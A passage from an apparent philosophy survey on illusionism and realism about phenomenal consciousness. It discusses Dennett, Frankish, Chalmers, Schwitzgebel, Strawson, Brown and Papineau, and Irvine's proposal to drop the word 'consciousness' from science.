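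Interactionism agrees with common sense about why people say what they say, but it requires gaps in the physical causes of behaviour. Frankish objects that scientists studying the mind have found no independent need for exotic physical processes. Evidence could at least count for or against interactionism, unlike epiphenomenalism, which makes the same predictions about the brain as materialism.

Even if they are right, they may have shown less than it seems. Suppose that a non-physical mind carries out a computation and affects the brain only through the result. Someone could then explain the shopper's remark by describing the computation, without saying that experience carries it out. Chalmers uses this case to show that an interactionist can accept a topic-neutral solution to the meta-problem. He compares the role of experience here to that of neurons on the usual physicalist view, where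 a computational explanation of behaviour need not mention neurons even though they carry out the computation.

The comparison shows that P2 can be false even when a good explanation leaves experience out. It also shows that something other than experience might have had the same effects, so an eliminativist will ask why anyone should think that experience is the cause. The quantum version has a further problem, because if nearly every possible outcome would have led the shopper to say that she is conscious, then something that happened before the collapse already explains why she says it.

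Some philosophers try to give experience a causal role without positing gaps in physics. They suggest that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that experience, or something simpler from which experience arises, does the causing. Chalmers finds views of this type promising but grants that it is hard to see how experience could play exactly the required role. He suggests that one way to remove the coincidence would be to develop a view on which only experience could play that role. Frankish objects that this approach is extravagant, because it would make all physical causation phenomenal in order to keep a role for human pain.

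### Identifying experience with brain states

Many physicalists accept P1 but reject P2. They identify pain with a state of the brain, so pain causes whatever that state causes, including the cry when someone burns her hand. On this view, pain adds nothing to the physical explanation only because that explanation already includes it. M1 fails for the same reason, as it does for tables and the particles that make them up.

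A posteriori physicalists compare the identity of pain and a brain state to that of water and H2O, which chemists had to discover. They say people recognise their pains directly, using concepts with no built-in connection to concepts of the brain, and so cannot work out the identity by thought alone. Papineau, replying to Chalmers in 2019, holds that this orthodox physicalism gives a natural answer to the meta-problem.

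Klein and Barron defend materialism with an interventionist account of explanation, on which explaining something means finding out what one could change to make a difference to it. They argue that the interventions that resolve the hard problem should also resolve the meta-problem. Suppose that altering one brain process changed both how a burn felt and what the patient said about it. A physicalist would take this as a sign that the feeling *is* the process. A dualist could say that the process causes the feeling, so the experiment alone would not decide between the two views.

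Identity theorists don't have to accept that pains cause nothing, as epiphenomenalists do, or that physics has gaps, as interactionists do. But they struggle to explain how a feel could be a physical property. Most of them deny that the feel of pain is private, indescribable or intrinsic (belonging to the pain apart from its relations to anything else). Frankish asks what then remains of the feel. If all that remains is a brain state that causes people to think they have a feel, then the identity theorist has unknowingly become an illusionist.

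Tartaglia makes the same point about concepts in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*. He compares the physicalist's task to showing that the ideas of a square and a circle are ideas of one thing. When he looks at a flower and attends to the red of his experience, he thinks of it as an inner display of colour, unlike anything on the petals or in his brain, rather than as something whose nature he does not know. He argues that if the concept of experience were as empty as some physicalists say, nobody would have found consciousness puzzling.

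This shows that people hold many beliefs about phenomenal red that are incompatible with its being a brain state. It does not show that those beliefs are part of the concept, since people can also have mistaken beliefs about things that exist. A discourse eliminativist can instead object that if pain is a brain state, a scientist can describe it completely in neurological terms. The identity theorist would then have defended the existence of pain without showing that science needs the concept.

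### Dennett's "Quining Qualia"

Illusionists think that realists accept these difficulties for the sake of something that does not exist. Their main predecessor is Dennett, who argued in his 1988 essay *Quining Qualia* that nothing about conscious experience fits the traditional description of qualia. Philosophers had traditionally taken qualia to be indescribable, intrinsic, private and directly known. The verb "quine" is Dennett's joke about W. V. O. Quine, and it means to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant.

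One of Daniel Dennett's examples concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the coffee they have tasted for years. Chase says it tastes the same as ever, but he has stopped liking that taste. Sanborn says it now tastes different to him, and he would still like the old taste if he could have it back. A believer in qualia will say that each man's quale either has or has not changed. But neither man can find out just by attending to the coffee in his mouth, since he also has to remember how it used to taste, and his memory may have changed. Tests on his tongue and brain might help, but then other people could correct him about something he was supposed to know directly and better than anyone else.

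A realist can answer that Chase still knows how the coffee tastes to him now, even if he is wrong about how it tasted last year. The example therefore shows that people have less authority over their experience than the tradition claimed, but leaves open whether they have any. This would not satisfy Dennett, because he also wants to shift the burden of proof. Biologists no longer assume that a vital force exists until someone disproves it, and he thinks anyone who appeals to private, subjective properties should likewise first have to show that doing so is not a mistake.

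*The end of qualia* (Balconi, Cardella and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection that includes Manzotti and Perconti's "Quining Qualia Again: Ten Reasons". Manzotti and Perconti argue, among other things, that qualia cause nothing, that no observation could detect them, and that knowledge does not require them. They do not deny that things appear to people, only that appearing involves private inner properties. Balconi and colleagues think the concept of qualia has been useful, because it forced scientists who studied only access consciousness to say why they had left experience out. Someone could use this against P3, because a concept may be worth keeping for the questions it raises even if it explains nothing.

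### What illusionists keep and what they must explain

Frankish introduces illusionism with the example of psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Faced with a convincing demonstration, scientists could revise physics to make room for it, explain it with forces they already know, or look for the trick. He compares dualists to scientists who would revise physics, identity theorists to those who would appeal to known forces, and illusionists to those who would look for the trick.

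In his terminology, a quasi-phenomenal property is a physical property, perhaps a very complicated one, that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. When the shopper looks at a tomato, her visual system enters a state that carries information about the tomato's colour and position and prepares various reactions. Another process in her brain monitors that state without registering its complexity, and represents it as having a simple inner redness that nothing actually has. The state itself is real and affects what she does. Quasi-phenomenal redness is the property of the state that typically causes this representation.

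Illusionism differs from the common view that experiences have a feel but people are wrong about some of its features, for instance in thinking it indescribable. Frankish calls the common view weak illusionism and regards it as a form of realism. Chalmers, who rejects illusionism, agrees that only the strong form could dissolve the hard problem, because the problem arises once we grant that there is something it is like to be in pain.

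Illusionists don't have to explain how the brain produces phenomenal properties, but they do have to explain why we seem so vividly to have them. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. The explanation can't rely on an inner representation that has a feel of its own, because illusionists answer the objection that an illusion is itself an experience by denying that the illusion involves any such representation. They must also explain how a brain can represent a property that nothing has, and why the illusion persists in people who have stopped believing in it.

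He suggests that the concept of phenomenal red may combine a general idea of a simple, directly known quality of experience with an ability to recognise when a certain kind of sensory state occurs. Someone at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm" picks out something real, such as a piece of muslin, but misdescribes it. Similarly, a person who thinks "this kind of phenomenal red" may recognise a real state of her brain but misdescribe it.

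The proposal explains how people could be mistaken about their experience, but not why the mistake is so hard to shake off. Frankish later offers a cause in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024). Each thing a person perceives sets off changes in attention, expectation, motivation and emotion. He suspects that the brain evolved systems that track these changes and build simplified models of them, because social creatures benefit from knowing how things affect them. A person would then detect her whole reaction to a burn as a single awful quality. Shabasson (2021) offers a different solution, based partly on the hypotheses that people cannot introspect how their brains classify their sensory states and that they are disposed to think those classifications infallible.

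These are sketches of mechanisms, and nobody has shown that a system built this way would be as convinced of its own feelings as people are. If someone did, realists would have to say what could justify their confidence in experience once science had explained away every intuition in its favour, a question Frankish (2019) puts to them in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*.

Tartaglia thinks the physicalist version of illusionism undermines itself. If he closes his eyes and judges that there is a vivid patch of red, the illusionist must say that he has no evidence for this, since nothing in his brain or anywhere else is like such a patch. His judgement would then be a sort of compulsion, which he compares to Tourette's syndrome. He adds that people arrived at physics by relying on experience. If Egyptologists found that a book central to their subject was completely unreliable,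 they would have to doubt much of what they believed about Egypt. He thinks physicalists who accept illusionism should doubt physics for the same reason.

The illusionist can answer that people's judgements about their experience are wrong about its nature but still track differences in it. Someone who says she sees a red patch and then a green one has usually been in two different brain states. Physics rests on what people observed about stars and falling bodies, not on their theories of how observation feels. If D2 is true, so that reliable responses plus the ability to make judgements are enough for perceptual knowledge, astronomers could have learned about the stars even if they were mistaken about phenomenal properties. Tartaglia would reject D2, because he holds that people are aware of their experiences only through what realists call their phenomenal aspects. The strength of his objection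 about physics therefore depends on the strength of the case against D2.

### Illusionism and eliminativism about the concept

Illusionists are entity eliminativists about phenomenal properties, but they need not be discourse eliminativists. Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism" because it suggests that belief in phenomenal properties is just a bad theory and that people should stop talking about them. He compares such talk with the remark that King Lear's anguish in the last act was heartbreaking. The remark has a point even though there was no anguish on the stage and the actor's gestures were not what was heartbreaking. Frankish expects talk about how things feel to continue outside science, but he thinks it might be wiser for scientists to abandon the terms "phenomenal properties" and "phenomenal consciousness".

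Frankish also says that conscious experiences exist. In the 2024 paper, he denies *irreducible subjectivity*, a supposed aspect of experience that exists only for the person who has it and that no functional description could capture. Illusionists do not deny that people are in pain, just as Hippocrates did not deny that people had seizures when he argued that epilepsy was not a divine affliction. Galen Strawson replies that this only uses the word "consciousness" for something else.

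Irvine holds nearly the opposite combination of views. She wants scientists to give up the concept of consciousness, while illusionists such as Frankish would keep it as long as nobody takes it to involve phenomenal properties. She too doubts that there is a genuine hard problem, and says that her position makes it especially important to explain why people think there is one.

### Is the disagreement only about a word?

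Illusionists and a posteriori physicalists agree that people are entirely physical, and they often give similar explanations of why experience seems to be something more. Brown and Papineau conclude in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter* that the two sides disagree only about how to make the word "conscious" more precise.

Brown and Papineau compare two episodes in science. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and when they found that no fluid flows from hot things to cold ones, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Astronomers once thought that stars were fixed in celestial spheres that turned around the earth, but when they found that there were no such spheres, they concluded only that people had been wrong about what stars were. Brown and Papineau think that nothing had settled the meaning of either word. Physicists could have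 said that caloric had turned out to be a form of energy, and astronomers could have said that there were no stars. Brown and Papineau therefore reject the explanation that being a fluid was part of the meaning of "caloric" while being fixed in a sphere was never part of the meaning of "star".

They also explain why words are so often indeterminate in this way. A concept needs some descriptive content, because a person who points at a shoe and says "that" might mean this particular shoe, shoes in general or the leather. But if the concept includes too much, nothing will fit it. Between these extremes, people can leave its exact content undecided as long as everything they assume is true. Chemists don't have to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, because atoms do have nuclei. Until recently, most people were confident that conscious states were not physical, so nobody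 had to decide whether "conscious" *meant* something non-physical. Physicalists do have to decide, and past usage doesn't settle the question.

Brown and Papineau consider the objection that if people cannot help thinking of consciousness as non-physical, being non-physical must be part of the concept. They answer that people also found it very natural to think of the stars as fixed in spheres. They accept that physicalists and dualists disagree about facts, such as whether a perfect physical duplicate of a person must be a duplicate in every respect.

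Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, notes that some physicalists accept so much illusion that the difference between weak and strong illusionism becomes merely verbal. Chalmers agrees that what illusionists call "phenomenal consciousness" is partly a verbal choice. But he thinks introspective concepts purport to pick out simple, primitive properties, so illusionists, who deny that anything has these properties, should say that phenomenal consciousness does not exist.

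Brown and Papineau make a good case that the public word "conscious" is indeterminate, but they are less convincing about introspection. Deciding how to use the word "length" would not settle whether the visual system represents the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal. Similarly, if part of the brain monitors sensory states, there may be a fact about whether it represents them as having properties they lack. Illusionists say that it does, while a physicalist who thinks that people simply recognise their brain states can say that it does not. Brown and Papineau could reply that what such a mechanism represents is also indeterminate. But they explain the indeterminacy of words by saying that speakers never needed to decide what the words meant, and this explanation does not apply to a mechanism whose workings nobody decides.

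If they are right about the word, no discovery about the brain could force a physicalist to deny that there is phenomenal experience, since she could always keep the term and revise its meaning, and the choice would be a practical one. They think it is more sensible to get used to the idea that conscious states are physical than to announce that there is no consciousness, though they do not claim to know how the practical arguments will turn out. They concede that practical reasons can favour elimination in other cases. If the persecutors at Salem had learned that the women on trial had no supernatural powers, it would have been perverse to go on calling them witches, because the accusation depended on those powers. Whether "experience" is more like "witch" or more like "star" depends on what people use the word for.

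## Whether phenomenal experience is a theoretical posit or something known directly

Many realists about phenomenal experience object to P3, the rule that serious inquiry should drop whatever adds nothing to its explanations. They think the rule applies only to things that people posited to explain something else, and that experience was never one of these. People in Salem believed in witches partly because witchcraft seemed to explain why their neighbours fell ill, but a man with toothache does not infer the ache to explain why he is holding his jaw.

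Chalmers gave this reply in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, where he called experience "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives". He argued that if a biologist has explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, anyone who objects that she has not explained how it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene", which means whatever does those things. But if a neuroscientist has explained how people tell colours apart and report them, someone can still ask, without misunderstanding any word, why they experience the colours.

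Dennett challenged Chalmers to produce independent evidence for "postulating" experience. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers answered that nobody postulates experience, and that physicists have no independent evidence for space and time either, because all the evidence for them is already about where and when things happen.

His reply amounts to a short argument.

E1. People know that they have phenomenal experience, and they do not know it by inferring it as the explanation of something else.

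E2. If people know of something in this way, its failure to explain other things is no reason to drop it.

E3. So the failure of phenomenal experience to explain other things is no reason to drop it.

E2 is hard to deny, so the dispute is about E1. Someone who can see a stain on the carpet is justified in believing in it without showing that it explains anything. Illusionists agree that something happens in a man with toothache, that he hates it and that he judges himself to be in pain. To establish E1, a realist has to show that the man also knows there is something it is like to be in this state, beyond his reactions and judgments.

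Chalmers concedes that all his arguments take phenomenal consciousness for granted. Dennett reported that when he examined his own mind, he found only reactions and abilities, such as the ability to be moved to tears. Chalmers says that when he examines his, he finds the experience of emotion and the visual field much more obvious. Dennett also suggested that subtracting the functions would leave nothing. Chalmers replies with an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. Nothing noteworthy may be left of a colour without its hue, but colour is still more than hue, because it also has brightness and saturation.

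Chalmers thinks the burden of proof lies with Dennett. He reports that in informal surveys a large majority said that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. The surveys are weak evidence for E1, because respondents have usually just heard a philosopher explain the question. Frankish's motto in *Not Disillusioned* is Sherlock Holmes's remark that nothing is more deceptive than an obvious fact. He thinks the realist's reply begs the question, and that both sides should describe what needs explaining in a way that leaves open whether it is phenomenal experience or only the illusion of it.

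### Where the concept comes from

E1 would be false if people arrived at the idea of phenomenal experience by theorising. Peebles (2024), in *Eliminativism about Phenomenology*, argues that they did. On his view, introspection does not present conscious states as having a phenomenology, or phenomenal character, and people introduce that notion when they reflect on what they find through introspection. He thinks this is a mistake and that they should eliminate the notion.

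Unlike Peebles, illusionists trace the mistake to introspection itself. Frankish and Sklutova (2022), in *Illusionism and its place in contemporary philosophy of mind*, describe the illusion as an artefact of introspection's limitations. For illusionists, the mistake is like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line looks longer than the other. For Peebles, it is more like concluding that the sun circles the earth after seeing only that its position in the sky has changed.

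If Peebles is right, philosophers merely drew a bad conclusion, and nobody has to explain how a brain could produce so vivid an illusion. But people who give up a bad theory usually stop finding it tempting, and some who deny phenomenal experience are still tempted to believe in it. Dennett wrote in 2013 that if he squints just right, consciousness seems to be something more than everything it does for us. He called this a "hunch" that he had learned not to trust. Such a hunch is less like a perceptual illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, than an illusionist might want, but it is more persistent than Peebles's account would lead one to expect.

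One way to decide whether phenomenal experience is a theoretical posit or something known directly would be to find out whether people who have never studied philosophy have the idea of it. They seem to, because they talk readily about what it is like to give birth or to lose a job. Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that this talk does not show that they believe in phenomenal consciousness, because philosophers who write about it use "what it's like" in a technical sense. He concludes that there is no compelling evidence that lay people have this belief, and that nobody can yet say whether common sense favours realists or eliminativists.

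Owesen also infers that the phrase "what it's like" is uninformative about phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, someone who does not already understand the term "phenomenal" will not learn its meaning from the phrase. Mathematicians and physicists usually define their technical terms, but philosophers have mostly explained "phenomenal" with near-synonyms and examples. *Phenomenal consciousness so-called* argues that obscurities in the term cause many of the problems that Chalmers and Block find in explaining perception.

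All this undermines the appeal to surveys and to common sense, but E1 could still be true. "Sodium chloride" is a technical term, but it refers to something people put on their food long before the term existed. In his blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), the realist Eric Schwitzgebel grants that the terminology is recent and technical, and that this invites suspicion that philosophers made the concept up. He tries to remove that suspicion by explaining the concept without any theory.

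### Schwitzgebel's innocent definition

Frankish asked what is left of phenomenal experience once realists stop calling it private, indescribable or non-physical. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel (2016) answers with a definition that he thinks still picks out something interesting.

He cannot define the concept by breaking it into simpler ones, because he thinks it has no parts. He also cannot define it by what experience causes, because philosophers disagree about whether experience causes anything. So he uses examples, as one might explain "furniture" by pointing to tables, chairs and lamps, and then to doors and sinks for contrast.

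His positive examples include the swarm of colours people see when they press their palms against their closed eyes, the imagined tune of "Happy Birthday", sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of one's fingernails, one's standing readiness to answer "twenty-four" when asked for six times four, and the brain's response to a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another covers it. He uses "phenomenal consciousness" for whatever, to common sense, most obviously sets the first group apart from the second.

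Schwitzgebel also requires that the definition leave room for wonder. Someone who has grasped the concept should be able to wonder whether snails are conscious, or whether she is conscious of her feet in her shoes when she isn't attending to them. The wonder need not last. For example, someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis before noticing that it never does, because y equals (x − 1)² + 1 and is never less than 1. Similarly, someone may wonder how consciousness is related to the brain even if an argument could show that it is a brain process.

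He assumes that one obvious concept fits the examples and that the positive examples share something important. He does not claim that experiences are simple, indescribable, intrinsic, private or non-physical, and he guesses that these claims are false as generalisations.

*A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (Downes, 2023) summarises a dialogue in which Frankish questioned the second assumption. When someone asks Ordinary Person Keith what his experiences have in common, he has no answer. To him, seeing blue is just seeing blue, and feeling pain is just feeling pain. Schwitzgebel replies that we can use the word for whatever the examples have in common. That seems fair, since most people can recognise furniture without being able to say what makes something furniture.

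Frankish's more damaging reply, in *Not Disillusioned*, is to accept Schwitzgebel's definition. An illusionist can agree that the positive examples share a feature, and suggest that in each case the person is in a state whose properties dispose her to judge that it is phenomenal. Frankish therefore thinks Schwitzgebel has found a neutral description of what needs explaining, but has not shown the existence of anything illusionists deny. According to Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, Frankish's main target is irreducible subjectivity, which Schwitzgebel's definition does not include.

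Schwitzgebel had anticipated the suggestion and objected that if being conscious simply meant being disposed to make such judgements, nobody could wonder whether a snail that makes no judgements is conscious. This shows that the *concept* he has in mind is not the concept of a disposition to judge, but the feature itself could still be that disposition. People could wonder whether water was H2O even though it is. Schwitzgebel himself allows that the shared feature may turn out to be functional.

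His definition therefore makes E1 very plausible, but in a sense that Frankish accepts. That still matters for the argument from explanatory dispensability, because anyone who wants to drop even this modest concept has to show that dreams, pains and imagined tunes have nothing important in common. Pointing out that no other theory needs the concept is not enough.

### Concepts that contain what they are about

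Chalmers wants to defend more than Schwitzgebel's modest concept. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), he tries to explain how people could know about experiences whose feel is distinct from anything physical or functional descriptions capture. He assumes that such experiences exist, and remarks that readers who disagree may want to stop reading there.

His account begins with Jackson's Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision before she leaves her black-and-white room and first sees red. When she looks at a tomato, she can think of the quality of her experience in four ways.

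| Kind of concept | How it picks out the quality |
|---|---|
| Relational, for a community | The quality that red things usually cause in people around her |
| Relational, for an individual | The quality that red things usually cause in her |
| Demonstrative | "This quality", whatever it may be |
| Pure | The quality as it is in itself |

Before she left the room, Mary could use the first two concepts without knowing what it was like to see red. Outside, she can think "*This* quality is such-and-such", where "such-and-such" expresses the pure concept. Chalmers argues that this thought is informative, so the pure concept must differ from the demonstrative one. He compares Mary with Jack, whose friend Jill has promised to show him her favourite shape. When she shows him a circle, he can think "Her favourite shape is this shape", but he learns something more when he thinks "This shape is a circle".

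Some physicalists explain Mary's new thought without appealing to a special property. *Reducing the Phenomenal* describes her as thinking about a single perceptual content in two ways, in scientific terms and simply as "this". Chalmers objects that "this" leaves open which quality she is attending to, while what Mary learns specifies the quality. His objection depends on Mary grasping the quality in a way that goes beyond being able to recognise and point to it, which the physicalist doubts.

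Chalmers then imagines Inverted Mary, a physical duplicate of Mary to whom ripe tomatoes look the way grass looks to Mary. Both leave their rooms and say the same things, but they learn different things about what tomatoes look like. Since they are physically alike, he concludes that their new concepts differ because their experiences differ.

Chalmers calls Mary's new concept a *direct phenomenal concept*. She forms it by attending to a quality of her experience and incorporating that quality into the concept. Chalmers pictures the quality as filling a slot in the concept, so that a different quality would give the concept a different content. The experience is part of what makes the concept the one it is, a relation Chalmers calls "constitution". A tomato that makes someone think of soup, by contrast, merely causes the thought.

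Nobody can form a concept of height this way. If a two-metre object looks one metre tall to someone, attending to it may give her a concept of one metre, because the object's real height affects her concept only through how tall it looks.

Mary has a *direct phenomenal belief* when she applies her new concept to the experience that gives the concept its content, in the same act of attention. Such a belief cannot be false, because the experience it is about also determines what the concept means. Chalmers stresses that few beliefs are of this kind. Someone who thinks "I am in pain" is usually applying a concept she already had, and can be wrong. For example, a person who expects a burn may briefly take a cold sensation for a hot one. Her direct concept, if she forms one, is of the cold quality, and her mistake is to classify that quality as hot.

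People can also be wrong about whether they have a direct phenomenal belief. In another of his examples, Nancy attends to a square as if it were one exact shade of red, without noticing that its left and right halves differ. Her act of attention picks out no shade, so she has no direct phenomenal belief, though she might think she has one.

### What acquaintance is supposed to do

A belief that cannot be false may still be unjustified. Someone who guesses that a mathematical theorem is true cannot be wrong, because theorems are necessarily true, but she has no reason to believe it. Chalmers therefore needs something other than infallibility to justify direct phenomenal beliefs. He proposes that people are acquainted with the qualities of their experiences, and that this acquaintance justifies the beliefs, though other considerations can override that justification.

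Chalmers models this on inference. When a person infers a new belief from an existing one, the contents of the two are suitably related, the existing belief causes the new one, and the existing belief is justified. In Mary's case, the content of her belief matches the quality of her experience, the experience partly constitutes the belief, and she is acquainted with the quality. *Introspective Acquaintance* lists several philosophers with related accounts of introspection, including Brie Gertler. In Gertler's account, a person introspects a state when it is embedded in another state, and the embedding directs the person's attention to it, whereas Chalmers thinks the attention comes first.

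The account gives epiphenomenalists an answer to Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that people could not know about experiences that had no effect on their beliefs. Chalmers says that even a pain that causes nothing could be part of a belief about it, a connection he regards as closer than causation. The account also explains why Mary is better placed than a zombie who says the same things. Zombie Mary has no experience to fill the slot in her concept, so the concept is empty. She may think she has learned something, but she has gained no new knowledge of any fact.

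An eliminativist will ask how Mary knows that she has the experience. If she answers with another judgement about it, Zombie Mary will make a matching one. Chalmers can reply that Mary's evidence is the experience itself, which Zombie Mary lacks, whatever she says. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that Mary has the experience.

Chalmers says that one may treat acquaintance as a theoretical notion. He infers it because it would explain both how people can form direct phenomenal concepts and why the resulting beliefs have a special standing. In that case acquaintance is a posit, even if experience is not, and someone who denies that people have this special knowledge has no reason to posit it. Bertrand Russell held instead that people are acquainted with acquaintance itself. Chalmers has some sympathy with this idea but does not rely on it.

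### Has Chalmers revived the Given?

Chalmers responds to Sellars's inconsistent triad by rejecting the same claim Sellars did, that sensing something red is already knowing that it is red. He holds that most experiences pass without the person forming any belief about them, and that experience becomes relevant to knowledge only when someone attends to it, forms a concept and makes a judgement.

Chalmers then considers a dilemma he finds in Laurence BonJour, Davidson and McDowell. If an experience involves no concepts, a person cannot infer a belief from it. But if the experience merely causes the belief, it cannot justify the belief. Chalmers doubts the second part, because in inference one belief also causes another. His main answer is that the dilemma leaves out constitution, in which the experience is part of the belief and so is neither merely its cause nor a premise for it.

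McDowell might add that a person must be able to state her justification, which requires concepts. Chalmers replies, following Christopher Peacocke, that she can use a concept to refer to an experience even if the experience itself involves none, just as she can mention a stone in a sentence without the stone being a word.

These answers succeed against the arguments as stated. Chalmers has described how a state without concepts might justify a belief, and if this account is coherent, neither the triad nor the dilemma rules it out. In the joint argument from Sellars and Davidson, he would reject C3, the premise that only a state that represents something as being so can be a person's reason.

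Sellars also held that people must learn concepts before they can be aware of things as belonging to sorts. Chalmers objects that Sellars asserts this without arguing for it, but a follower of Sellars can use Chalmers's own account in reply. Chalmers allows that two people with the same visual experience may attend to the same patch of red, with one picking out an exact shade and the other a broader range of reds. The difference lies in what they bring to the experience, so being acquainted with the patch does not determine what either of them believes about it. The follower of Sellars will say that this acquaintance becomes a reason for belief only through the concepts they apply.

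Chalmers can accept much of this. He never claimed that acquaintance was enough without attention and concepts, and the patch might support both beliefs, since it is both that exact shade and red. But he needs acquaintance to contribute something that the concepts do not. Suppose a machine tells Mary's colour-blind friend to expect a red experience, and the friend and Mary both judge "I am having a red experience". It would be natural to say that Mary has a reason that her friend lacks. A follower of Sellars would say that Mary's advantage is her trained ability to report her sensations reliably. The example does not decide between these views, because Mary has both the ability and the experience.

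Even if Chalmers is right, he has defended only beliefs about experience. The shopper's belief that there is a tomato on the stall is about the tomato, and she normally forms no belief about her experience. Chalmers says that he has done nothing to close the gap between knowledge of experience and knowledge of the external world. His answer to Sellars therefore does not affect R4, the claim that perceptual knowledge requires only sensory responses and perceptual judgements.

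### Is seeming to be in pain already being in pain?

Galen Strawson thinks that none of this machinery is necessary. Strawson (2019), in *A hundred years of consciousness*, describes someone who is doubled up on the ground because a hypnotist has made him believe that he has been shot in the stomach. An onlooker might say that the pain is an illusion, since there is no wound. Strawson answers that "truly to seem to feel pain just is to be in pain", and that we have a moral reason to end the hypnosis. He applies the point to experience in general:

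T1. It seems to people that they have experiences.

T2. If it seems to someone that she is having an experience, she is having one.

T3. So people have experiences.

An illusionist can accept T1 and reject T2 by saying that the seeming is a judgement, or that it consists of one part of the brain representing another part as having a feel. Judging that one has a property does not normally give one the property. Similarly, when an invalid argument seems valid to someone, her impression is not itself a valid argument.

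In a 2018 reply to Strawson in the *New York Review of Books*, Dennett wrote that consciousness seems to many people who reflect on it to involve direct acquaintance with special properties, but that this is "a philosopher's illusion". He regarded Russell's claim that people know something of the essential nature of experience just by having it as the first step of a theory. He compared this to some people with cancer thinking they know something fundamental about their disease because it is theirs, when they know only how it seems to them.

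The cancer example does not quite answer Strawson's claim. A tumour differs from how it seems to the patient, and his claim is about the seeming. He also accepts that experiences are neural processes with many features that people cannot discover by having them. In his reply to Dennett, he quotes Dennett's 2007 statement that "there are no real seemings", only judgements that are about qualia in the way that John Updike's novels are about Rabbit Angstrom. Strawson takes this as proof that Dennett denies that consciousness, in the ordinary sense, exists.

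The hypnotized man who writhes on the ground as if shot in the stomach is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that seeming is only judging. If he merely judged that he had been shot, he might be frightened, but he would not necessarily writhe. An illusionist should say that his reaction also includes a representation of damage in his stomach and a powerful urge to make it stop, and that his brain represents the whole reaction as a single awful quality. The illusionist can then agree that the man's state is real and that the hypnotist should end it, but must still deny that the state has the awful quality, a denial Strawson finds absurd.

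Even the claim that seeming to feel pain is the same as being in pain is disputable as a claim about the word "pain". Owesen defends the view that pains are events in parts of the body such as fingers and feet. On this view, a man with nothing wrong in his stomach has no pain there, however much he suffers. Strawson could restate his argument in terms of an awful experience instead of a pain. The disagreement would then again be about whether there is anything more to the experience than how the man represents himself and reacts.

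Strawson accepts T2 because he thinks that, with experience, "the having is the knowing". Chalmers disagrees, holding that a person can have an experience without knowing anything about it. Shabasson (2024) says in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that most philosophers think phenomenal consciousness has two components: a state that is like something for the subject, and the subject's awareness of that state. A realist who separates these has to explain why the awareness could not occur without the state.

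If Strawson refuses to separate having an experience from knowing about it, he faces Sellars's triad. If having a pain is knowing that one is in pain, then a newborn with colic knows a fact about herself before she has learned any concepts. Strawson could answer that he means a different kind of knowing, the kind a person has of the taste of pineapple once she has eaten some. This is a reasonable sense of "knowing", but someone who knows the taste in this way does not yet contradict illusionists, who deny the proposition that there are phenomenal properties. To contradict them, she must also judge that the taste is a phenomenal property, and that judgment could be wrong.

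Strawson admits that he begs the question, and says that when things get crazy enough one has to. He imagines a theory on which consciousness is just pizza. Its defenders could insist that they believe in consciousness, since they believe in pizza, and anyone who replied that experience obviously isn't pizza would beg the question against them. The comparison shows that it can be reasonable to reject some theories without a neutral argument. But illusionists offer a reason to distrust the judgement Strawson relies on, since they try to explain why people would make it even if it were false. Nobody has given a similar explanation of how pizza could lead people to think they were conscious.

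Shenker defends a milder form of the view that Strawson attacks. She adopts his insult and calls her position "denialism", but defines it as the claim that first-person reports about the mind are unreliable. This avoids Strawson's objection, because people may have experiences even if their reports about them are unreliable. For the same reason, it does not support entity eliminativism about experience. It still threatens E1, since people may have experiences without knowing that they do if their only evidence is a faculty that often misleads them.

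An illusionist who accepted Strawson's conclusion would have to give up the claim that seeming is only judging or representing, and with it D4, the premise that experience is a posit and not something every theory must accommodate. Strawson would have to give up T2 to accept the illusionist's conclusion, and Chalmers would have to give up E1 for the kind of experience he has in mind. Schwitzgebel would have to give up almost nothing, because he never said that the feature his examples share is one an illusionist must deny.

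## What would replace experience in the science of mind

Schwitzgebel's examples of what is and is not an experience settle only the easy cases. Scientists who study consciousness mostly work on harder cases, such as whether a person experienced a word that appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They have many tests for this, which often give conflicting results. Irvine concludes that scientists should stop asking what people are conscious of and study the separate capacities that these tests measure.

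### Irvine's case against the word "consciousness"

Irvine (2011), in *Consciousness Science*, discusses two main groups of tests for whether people are conscious of something. In an objective test, people choose between fixed answers, such as whether a shape was a square or a circle, and count as conscious of the shape if they do better than chance. In a subjective test, they report what they saw or how sure they are. Objective tests give stable results, but they often count people as conscious of things they insist they did not see. Subjective tests stay closer to what people say about their own experience, but the results change with the instructions, the rewards and the choice of answers.

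As Irvine and Sprevak review it, the argument for dropping the word has roughly five steps.

I1. Different measures of consciousness often give different answers about the same person.

I2. Scientists have no acceptable way to decide which measure is right.

I3. The processes that the measures pick out have nothing in common that sets them apart from other processes of perception and thought.

I4. Scientists can describe these processes more clearly in narrower terms.

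I5. So scientists should use the narrower terms and drop "consciousness".

In support of I2, Irvine points out that a researcher who declares one test to be the right one settles by definition what she set out to discover. Brain scans do not help, because the researcher has to choose a test of behaviour before she can look for the brain activity that goes with it. If she chooses a generous test, she finds activity soon after the stimulus, and if she chooses a strict one, she finds later activity.

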